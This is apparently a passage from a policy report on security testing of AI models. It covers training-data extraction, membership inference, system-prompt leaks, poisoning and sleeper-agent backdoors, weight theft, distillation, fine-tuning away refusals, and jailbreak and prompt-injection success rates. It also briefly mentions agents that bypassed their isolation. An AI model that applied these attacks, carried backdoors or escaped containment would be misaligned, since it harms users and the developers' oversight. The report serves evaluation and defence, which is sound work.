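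The table isn't a ranking of the models, because each figure comes from a single run and the researchers used different settings for each model. Changing Gemini's settings considerably changed the amount recovered. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier. Its low figure therefore shows where its safeguards stopped the researchers and is weak evidence of how much of the book is in its weights.

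Harry Potter was also an unusually easy target. The researchers tried thirteen books and recovered 10 per cent or less of the book in most experiments. But even the 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that they got from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the method in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, when it still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, which may be more or less vulnerable. The results also don't apply directly to personal data. The internet holds many copies of a famous novel, and readers often quote it, whereas a private person's address may appear on only one page.

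### Why membership inference is a weak test

Someone who can tell that a record was in the training data can do harm even if the model never quotes the record. For example, if a developer trained a model on a debt-counselling service's files, anyone who could tell that a particular person's file was among them would learn that the person had sought help with debts.

The usual attack checks how well the model predicts a record. If the model predicts it much better than similar records, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. The method works best on a small model trained many times on the same few records. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, which may include a given record only once, so one record hardly changes its predictions. Much text is also repetitive. A bank letter that was never in the training data may share most of its sentences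 with thousands that were, and the model will predict it just as well.

It's also hard for outsiders to make a fair comparison. They need records that were certainly not in the training data, such as text that appeared after training ended. But newer text mentions new people, products and events, so a test may seem to work when it is only detecting which text is newer. A poor result is also hard to interpret, since the model may protect its training data or the attack may have been weak.

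Successful extraction gives much stronger evidence of membership. If a model produces thousands of words of a novel almost exactly, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting data for all four models, and none of the models could continue it. But a failed extraction doesn't show that a record was absent from the training data, so extraction can't replace membership inference for someone who wants to prove that a model did not learn from their data.

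Developers can run a better test than outsiders because they know what they trained on. They can set aside a random part of a dataset before training and later check whether an attack can tell it apart from the part they used. Both parts come from the same source and period, so the attack can't distinguish them by date. Developers can also plant invented records in the training data and see whether the attack finds them. If it misses records that the developer made easy to find, the test was too weak to show that the model passed.

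### The attacks that Europe's data protection authorities name

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data. A developer may argue that the regulation doesn't apply to a finished model because the model is anonymous, even though it was trained on personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considered such claims in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) remains the clearest example of a regulator naming the attacks that a generative model should withstand.

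Slides that the EDPB (2025) secretariat prepared for a webinar explain the test. A model can count as anonymous if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data directly from it, and very unlikely that someone could obtain such data by querying it. Authorities that assess the claim can look at how the developer designed the model, at audits and documentation, and at how well the model resists the following attacks:

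- attribute inference, which works out an unknown fact about a person in the training data;
- membership inference and model inversion, both of which ETSI's standard also names;
- exfiltration, or getting data out of the model;
- regurgitation, in which the model repeats training text;
- reconstruction, which rebuilds training records.

According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), the tests should cover widely known, state-of-the-art attacks. The attacks listed are examples, so the list can grow as attackers improve. It is also more specific than the AI Act's "confidentiality attacks". The purpose of the duty is clear, since a developer that wants the benefit of anonymity has to support its claim that the model is anonymous.

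The EDPB's list has weaknesses as a test plan. Some of the attacks overlap, since a model that regurgitates a record has also let someone reconstruct it. A developer could easily pass the membership inference test by choosing a weak attack. The list also doesn't apply to a developer that accepts that its model contains personal data, because that developer does not claim the model is anonymous and must comply with the GDPR in other ways.

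"Very unlikely" is also too vague for a tester to apply. If a passage has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in one attempt, it has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, which an attacker can automate. To get comparable results, an authority would have to specify how many attempts the probability covers and whether the attacker has the model's weights or only an account.

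### Song lyrics in a Munich court

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA had given ChatGPT simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a named song, and received the lyrics exactly or with small changes. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided for GEMA on almost every point (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

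The court held that OpenAI had copied the lyrics both in the model and in its answers. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception covers assembling the training data but not storing recognisable lyrics in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop, pay damages and disclose how it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them.

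The judgment matters for testing because the court accepted a comparison between the original lyrics and the model's answers to simple prompts as sufficient evidence that the model had memorised the lyrics, although GEMA didn't have OpenAI's training data. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, but said that responsibility could shift to a user who provoked them. Testers should therefore report what a model reproduces on a plain request separately from what it reproduces after a jailbreak. Reported this way, the Gemini and Grok results for Harry Potter would look worse for their developers than the Claude result, although Claude produced more of the book.

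OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, as Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* reported. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company argues that the court misunderstood the technology, because models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that someone could call up. That is true of most training data, but it doesn't explain how a model can reproduce a long text almost exactly. Cooper and colleagues therefore reject both the claim that models are copying machines and the claim that they contain only statistics.

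The same chamber ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, against Suno, whose model generates music. According to the court's press release, which DATEV published, GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a style, but no melody or rhythm, and the model still produced recognisable versions of six works. The court ruled out coincidence because the pieces were too long and complex. That judgment isn't final either.

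Other courts may disagree. In November 2025, the High Court of England and Wales took a different view of what counts as a copy in a case about an image generator (Mondaq, *GEMA v. Suno*, 2026). In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google at the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar said that the mining exception generally covers training, but he advised the court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had used the publisher's articles for it (Society for Computers & Law, *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*). His opinion isn't binding, but Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules*, report that the court usually follows its advisers and will rule in the coming months.

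### What developers could have to test

Testers can define success for verbatim extraction more precisely than for almost any other attack. They know the target text in advance and can have a program compare it with the output, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. They still have to decide how long and how close a match must be. An exact match of 50 tokens suits a passage of prose, but a bank card number is much shorter, and one wrong digit makes it useless. For short secrets, testers also need to rule out lucky guesses.

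The developer has much control over the result. It chooses the sources and can remove duplicates and personal details before training. Fox Rothschild also lists differential privacy as an available method, which limits how much any one record can influence the model, usually by adding random noise during training, but can make the model less accurate. A developer that hosts its model can also filter out answers that match the training data. The text remains in the weights, however, so testers should switch the filter off when they test open-weight models or any model that a developer claims is anonymous.

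Outsiders can repeat only part of the test. They can check a closed model for texts they already have, as GEMA did, but they can't search for private records they have never seen. They usually can't see token probabilities either, so they have to send many prompts to estimate how often a rare output occurs, and the company may change the product while they work. Even with an open-weight model, where the probabilities are available, they seldom have a full list of the training data. A regulator could solve most of these problems by having the developer give an independent tester a random sample of the training data and access to the probabilities. The tester would have to keep the sample confidential, since it might contain data that the test is meant to protect.

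To meet the condition of material harm, a security duty should focus on personal details, passwords and trade secrets that a user couldn't easily find elsewhere. It need not cover memorised passages from public statutes, which do no harm, or memorised novels, because copyright law already deals with the harm to their authors. Leaking one person's address is rarely a systemic risk under Article 55 of the AI Act, so this duty fits better in data protection law.

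Testing is relatively cheap for the developer, which already has the training data and the model's output probabilities. Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle than the expense. If the Munich court is right, a developer that records a memorised lyric is recording evidence of its own infringement, and Cooper and colleagues point out that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include a model. This gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. Mandatory tests by an independent party would take that decision away from them, and the regulator could limit how rights holders may use the results. Such limits would hurt authors whose books turned out to be in the model, so a regulator concerned with privacy might do better to leave books and lyrics out of the sample.

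A duty to run membership inference tests is harder to justify. A regulator could reasonably require them from developers that claim anonymity or train on especially sensitive records, provided they show that their attack can detect planted records. For other developers, a good result would be too weak as evidence to justify requiring the test.

### Why system prompts are different

In a post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that techniques for making Claude reveal its system prompt are not cybersecurity risks. The company doesn't intend to prevent them, and publishes its own prompts. Users may also have good reason to want to know an assistant's instructions, for example if a shop has told it to recommend the most profitable product.

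Anthropic loses little if someone extracts a prompt that it already publishes, but some integrators put secrets in their prompts. The bank might include the password to an internal database, or the amount above which it checks a payment for fraud. Anyone who got the assistant to print the prompt could use the password or keep each payment just below the limit.

System prompt leaks can do real harm, but they are a poor basis for a duty on the developer. The company deploying the model, such as a bank, decides what goes into the prompt, so the developer can't know whether a leak would reveal a password or an instruction to be polite. A model can also invent a convincing system prompt, so only someone with the original can tell whether an attack succeeded. And because a model reads the prompt and the user's questions as one text, training it to keep the prompt secret can make disclosure less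 likely but can't prevent it entirely.

A much better defence is for the bank to keep passwords in ordinary software that the model can't read, and to enforce payment limits there too. Its testers can then assume that an attacker has the whole prompt and check what that attacker could do with it.

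## Poisoning, theft and removal of safeguards

A tester can find jailbreaks, hijacking and data leaks by querying a finished model, because a successful attack shows up in what the model writes or does. Queries reveal much less about poisoning, theft and the removal of safeguards. A poisoned model can behave normally until someone uses a trigger phrase the tester doesn't know. A thief can copy a model's weights without sending it a prompt, and a competitor can copy its abilities with questions that look like ordinary use. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it after the developer has finished testing. For these attacks, a regulator has to examine the developer's data, security, customer accounts and release decisions as well as the model.

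### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

The most worrying result of poisoning is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated one in 2024 with a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave the year as 2024. With such a backdoor, the bank's email assistant could summarise messages correctly for months before anyone sent it the trigger.

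Testers can't find such a trigger by trying phrases at random. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 allow 8 × 10^15 combinations, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 250 years to try them all. Guessing a similar phrase rarely helps either, because backdoored models nearly always behaved normally when researchers gave them phrases that only resembled the trigger. A clean result therefore shows only that the model behaved well on the inputs the tester tried.

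### How little poison it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would have protected large models, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute.

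The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

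To check whether the attack had worked, the researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

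The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The study has important limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to most criminals, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a current model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor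 that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues say earlier studies of whether backdoors persist are inconclusive.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the harder part, since someone who could place one page there could make the page longer. But it may not be very hard, as Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. A developer therefore can't point to the size of its training data as evidence that nobody has poisoned it.

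### Evidence about the data and the suppliers

ETSI requires records of public training data, which should include at least each source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection. If a researcher reports that a website carried poisoned text for one week in March, the developer can check whether it copied the site that week. The records can't reveal poison that nobody has noticed, and filters can miss it too. In one study that Souly and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to give certain responses to particular prompts without ever including those responses in its training data.

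Attackers can also reach a model through its developer's suppliers. Developers often build on another company's model or buy training examples from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. ETSI requires a security assessment of outside components, and an organisation that deploys a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing. Developers must also publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they release. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The bank can use it to confirm that it has the file the developer released, but not that the file was free of tampering before release.

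Detection has improved for some backdoors. In early 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that extracts fragments of text a model has memorised and tries them as triggers, since a backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples. The scanner needs access to the model's internals, and it works best on backdoors with a fixed trigger and a predictable response. A backdoor that subtly biases an agent's decisions would be much harder to recognise.

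A regulator can test how well a developer detects backdoors with a planted-backdoor exercise. An independent team puts harmless backdoors into some copies of a model, leaves other copies clean, and asks the developer's staff to tell them apart. The team then reports how many backdoors the staff found, how many clean copies they wrongly flagged, and how long they took. If the staff miss most of the backdoors, their clean scan of the real model is weak evidence that it has none. Finding them all is encouraging, but a real attacker may have used a method the exercise didn't include.

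Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. This advantage lasts only if the developer keeps the data, or good records of it, and can search again when better methods appear. Regulators can therefore reasonably require developers to keep records and run exercises with planted backdoors, but not to certify that a model contains no backdoor, since no developer could honestly do so.

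### Stealing the weights

A thief might obtain a model's weights by stealing an engineer's password, exploiting a flaw in a cloud server or bribing an employee. None of these methods depends on how the model answers prompts, so testing protection against weight theft means testing the developer's organisation.

RAND, an American research institute, proposed a way to grade that protection in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, defined by the attackers that a developer should be able to keep out:

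1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders;
4. the standard operations of the most capable state hacking groups;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The levels could make the AI Act's duty of adequate cybersecurity more precise. Signatories to the Code of Practice already name the attackers they intend to keep out, and a regulator could go further and require a specific level for models with certain capabilities. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon needs better protection than one that writes advertising copy, even if both cost the same to train.

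At the lower levels, an outside team can try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte. Copying that much data at 100 megabits per second takes roughly 22 hours, so limiting outgoing traffic to that speed gives the developer time to notice. The team can report how far it got and when the alarm went off.

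This approach doesn't work at the top levels, because hired testers can't blackmail employees or match the resources of an intelligence service. Assessors instead have to check whether the right measures are in place, for example by finding out how many people can copy the weights and whether any one of them can do it alone. ETSI requires separate development environments where staff get only the access they need. The developer should also treat its own models as possible intruders, since the OpenAI agents that bypassed their isolation in 2026 were already running on the company's infrastructure.

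The grade describes the organisation only at the time of the assessment, and a new data centre or a careless change of permissions can make the grade out of date. Regulators can reasonably require regular independent assessments, but should keep confidential the detailed findings, which would help a thief.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that it is a common way to create synthetic training data. Distillation becomes theft, or at least a breach of contract, when a company secretly distils a competitor's model against its terms.

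The most valuable outputs are the reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. Developers usually hide the full steps, so distillers try to make the model repeat them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that distillers may also ask a model to criticise someone else's reasoning or explain how it would grade an answer. It notes that people do all of this for harmless reasons too.

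In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for several of them.

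| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic has an interest in them because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips. A US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), backs the general claim and names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. But the advisory includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, even though it dates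 R1 to early 2025. Either some of the data went into later versions or the list is wrong.

China rejects the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. He calls distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that American developers have also been accused of training on pirated books. Neither argument addresses the claim about fraudulent accounts.

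### Why accounts matter more than answers

Prompts used to distill a model can look like ordinary customer requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt is unremarkable on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Refusing every such prompt would also turn away real analysts, so the developer has to look for the pattern across accounts.

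ETSI requires developers that give customers access through a programming interface to protect it against attack, and suggests limiting the rate of queries. Limits on each account do little against a large network of accounts. Infobae reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many ordinary users send. A developer could detect this forwarding only by linking the accounts, for example through shared payment details or synchronised traffic.

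Banning accounts helps only briefly if the distiller has more. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some laboratories also buy records of other people's conversations from resellers, so the developer has no suspicious account to close.

Defences in the model still have some value. According to Infobae, Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable because it was too well defended, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But another laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the laboratory used those that worked in a larger campaign. A test with a fixed list of techniques would not reproduce that kind of search.

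A more useful test would have an independent team pose as a distiller, with a fixed budget and access to resellers, and count the exchanges it collected before the developer noticed. The team should also measure how often the developer's detection flags innocent customers. This matters particularly because the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A hospital or bank flagged by mistake could get worse answers without knowing it. Safety researchers could also be flagged, because they send thousands of strange, repetitive prompts when testing for jailbreaks or extraction.

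The case for requiring developers to test resistance to distillation is weaker than for weight theft. Much of the harm is commercial, and developers already have strong reason to prevent it. The public also has an interest, because the original model's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The case for requiring the test will be stronger if others confirm this finding.

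For now, regulators could require developers to report large campaigns and share the signs that identify them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced in April that they would share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). *AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, a think tank that favours government intervention, argues that the industry's own defences are necessary but not enough.

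### Training the refusals out of a model

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, so they don't need a jailbreak. Models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and longest stage of training. Developers later teach them to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples. An attacker can reverse this second step by fine-tuning the model on examples of an assistant that complies, which removes most of the refusals but leaves most of the knowledge. Other methods edit the weights directly, without further training.

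Refusals can also weaken by accident. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. If the bank trains a model on its old letters to teach it the house style, the bank should test the safeguards again.

The problem also affects hosted models when the developer offers a fine-tuning service. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. But a company that runs such a service can screen the training data, test the resulting model and shut it down.

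One way researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model's weights so that the simulated attack fails. Tamirisa and colleagues reported promising results with this approach in 2024, but Qi and colleagues then found that modest changes to the attack could defeat such defences, which worked best against the fine-tuning their designers had anticipated.

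Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and AISI reported in 2025 that models trained on filtered data were much better than models with safeguards added afterwards at resisting attempts to teach them about biological threats. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering is likely to be harder for cyberattacks, because the knowledge they require overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

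These methods can make an attack harder but not impossible, because whoever holds the weights can keep training the model until it learns what it lacked.

### Whether regulators should require the test

The main argument for requiring developers to test whether safeguards can be removed from an open-weight model is that they can't undo its release. A developer can respond to a jailbreak in a hosted model by adding a classifier the same day, but an open-weight model stripped of its refusals can circulate for years. Testing for removal also reflects what attackers will do, whereas a jailbreak test of an open-weight model measures an obstacle that a determined attacker can remove. The test is practical because the developer has the weights, equipment and expertise to do what an outsider would do later.

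The objection to a legal requirement that safeguards survive fine-tuning is that no reliable defence exists. Every capable open-weight model would fail, so the requirement would amount to a ban on releasing such models. That would hurt researchers who need to inspect models, companies that want to keep their data on their own machines, and small developers that can't afford to train a model from scratch. It would also leave more of the market to the few companies that sell access to closed models.

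The objection rules out requiring developers to pass such a test, but regulators can still require them to run it. A developer can remove the safeguards itself before release and measure what the resulting model can do. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. It fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach the high capability level in its safety framework. A developer with such a result can release the model even though its refusals are easy to remove, because removing them would help an attacker little.

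If a model with its safeguards removed could give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, the developer should withhold the weights. A law requiring this would ban the release of weights only for such models. The assessment should take into account what people can already download, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is available without safeguards. But a developer shouldn't be able to justify each small increase in danger by pointing to the previous one.

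To make results comparable, the regulator would have to fix the attacker's budget of computing power, training data and expert time. A budget of a few hundred dollars would represent a hobbyist, and several million would represent a state or a large criminal group. Testers should report the model's capabilities at more than one budget, along with how much of its ordinary ability survived, because an attack that removes the refusals but ruins the model is less of a threat. They should also leave a wide margin below the capability level at which the developer would withhold the model, because in two years attackers will still have the same weights and will have better methods and cheaper computing.

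## What an attack success rate does and does not show

Tests of jailbreaks and hijacking usually produce an attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of chances to succeed. Testers decide what counts as a chance, how many times to try, which attacks to use, and who or what judges the outcome. Any of these decisions can change the rate more than a real difference between two models would.

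### Attempts, scenarios and attackers

Suppose ten testers attack the bank's email assistant in 40 scenarios, each with its own task and forbidden action. Together they make 25 attempts at each scenario, or 1,000 in all. Three of the testers succeed, with 20 successful attempts between them, all in the same four scenarios. The attack success rate is 2 per cent if it counts attempts, 10 per cent if it counts scenarios and 30 per cent if it counts testers.

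The bank can use the rate per attempt to work out how many of a batch of similar emails would get through, the rate per scenario to see how many of the forbidden actions an outsider could bring about, and the rate per attacker to see how common the necessary skill is. These rates can differ widely. In Gray Swan's published totals for 26 models, 2.8 per cent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but about 26 per cent of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once.

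In jailbreak research, the attack success rate is usually the share of goals (harmful requests that the attacker wants answered) that count as achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers can raise this rate by making it easier for a goal to count. One study they cite reported 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. Its own method got 392 answers to each request and could put forward the best one, while the rival got a single answer. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful answer 98 per cent of the time.

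### What repetition does

The formula for repeated extraction attempts also applies to independent attempts at jailbreaking and hijacking. But it requires the probability of success in a particular scenario, and using an average over many scenarios instead can give a very different result.

| How the weakness is spread | Average success per try | Scenarios broken within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
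|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario breaks 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| One scenario in ten breaks 5% of the time, the rest never | 0.5% | 10% | 10% |

If a developer publishes only the average success rate of 0.5 per cent, the bank cannot tell whether the weakness is spread evenly or concentrated in a few actions. If it is spread evenly, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get the bank's assistant to do almost anything. If it is concentrated, repeated attempts will help the attacker little, and the bank can remove the danger by taking away a few of the assistant's permissions.

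Real models seem to fall between the two. Gray Swan's strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 broke 4.7 per cent of scenarios at the first attempt and 63 per cent within a hundred. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had broken 33.6 per cent after ten. If every scenario had the same 4.7 per cent chance of being broken at each attempt, the rate would reach 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, although the attempts may also not have been independent.

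Repetition can also get past a model's refusals without any jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small and old model. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, their strictest automated grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests; in an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42 per cent. Testers who try a jailbreak 100 times should therefore also make the plain request 100 times, or they will attribute to the jailbreak successes that came from repetition.

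### What zero successes prove

Suppose that none of 300 independent attempts succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't say that it is zero. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives this limit approximately. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

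The attempts must be independent. If testers write 30 attacks and run each one ten times, they have 300 attempts but only 30 attacks. If each attack either works every time or never works, 30 failed attacks leave open the possibility that nearly 10 per cent of such attacks would work.

The limit also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers sampled. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for two models among 1,000 random combinations drawn from a collection of known techniques. By the method they use for their confidence intervals, up to about 0.4 per cent of combinations could work. Since there are more than 100 million valid combinations, that could mean about 400,000 universal jailbreaks. The result is not evidence about techniques outside the collection.

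Testers can also stop too soon. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its attacks for up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing, so a 200-round test would have given them a perfect score. An output filter let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. That is strong evidence that the filter works against this attacker, but the three-divided-by-trials rule doesn't strictly apply, because the attacker built each attempt on earlier ones.

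Sometimes an attack fails because the attacking software isn't working. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack on its own model in which the attacking program never got a signal that would let it tell better attempts from worse ones. The paper does not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness. To avoid mistaking a broken attack for a robust model, testers can first show that the attack works on an undefended model.

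### Errors in grading

A program or another model usually decides whether each attack worked. Suppose the true success rate is *a*, the grader recognises a share *t* of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of failures. The measured rate will be, on average,

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

If 1 per cent of attacks succeed, a grader that catches every success but also counts 2 per cent of failed attacks as successes will report a rate of about 3 per cent. About two-thirds of the successes it records will be false. If the developer then halves the true rate, the reported rate will fall only to about 2.5 per cent. The same grader would report 51 per cent for a model with a true rate of 50 per cent, so a grader that is accurate enough for poorly defended models may be useless for well-defended ones.

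The more answers a grader checks per request, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1 per cent false alarm rate that checks 50 answers per request would mark about 39.5 per cent of requests as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but it shows why testers have to check the grader on the whole procedure as well as on single answers.

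Grading errors can also bias a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50 per cent. A grader that is 80 per cent accurate on both gives a rate of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. They also cite a study in which two graders often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

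The most extreme disagreement between graders comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to a grader that only checked for words of refusal, and 2.7 per cent according to a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read the selected answers from one model, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. No grader they compared was always stricter than another, and they hadn't checked the language model's grading against independent human labels. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), apparent progress from one study to the next can depend substantially on the grader.

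Even with a perfect grader, an attack success rate can be misleading if the requests are faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that one asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy, so a model that answered the other nine might have done nothing wrong.

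For hijacking, a program can check the agent's actions, but testers still have to decide how closely those actions must match what the attacker wanted. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, count an attack as successful only if the agent uses the intended tool with every number correct and the text almost identical. Under that rule, an agent that paid the attacker the wrong amount would count as having resisted the attack.

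### When the attacker can adapt

A static test does not let attackers study a defence and look for a way round it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by attacking 12 published defences. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

Three of the defences add protective wording to the prompt, three train the model against known attacks, and four use a separate filter. The other two rely on a check that is meant to be kept secret from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to succeed. Most were programs that propose an attack, score the result and revise the attack. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

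The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them. For one defence, MetaSecAlign, it rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The table shows some of the results on AgentDojo, where an automated search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
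|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
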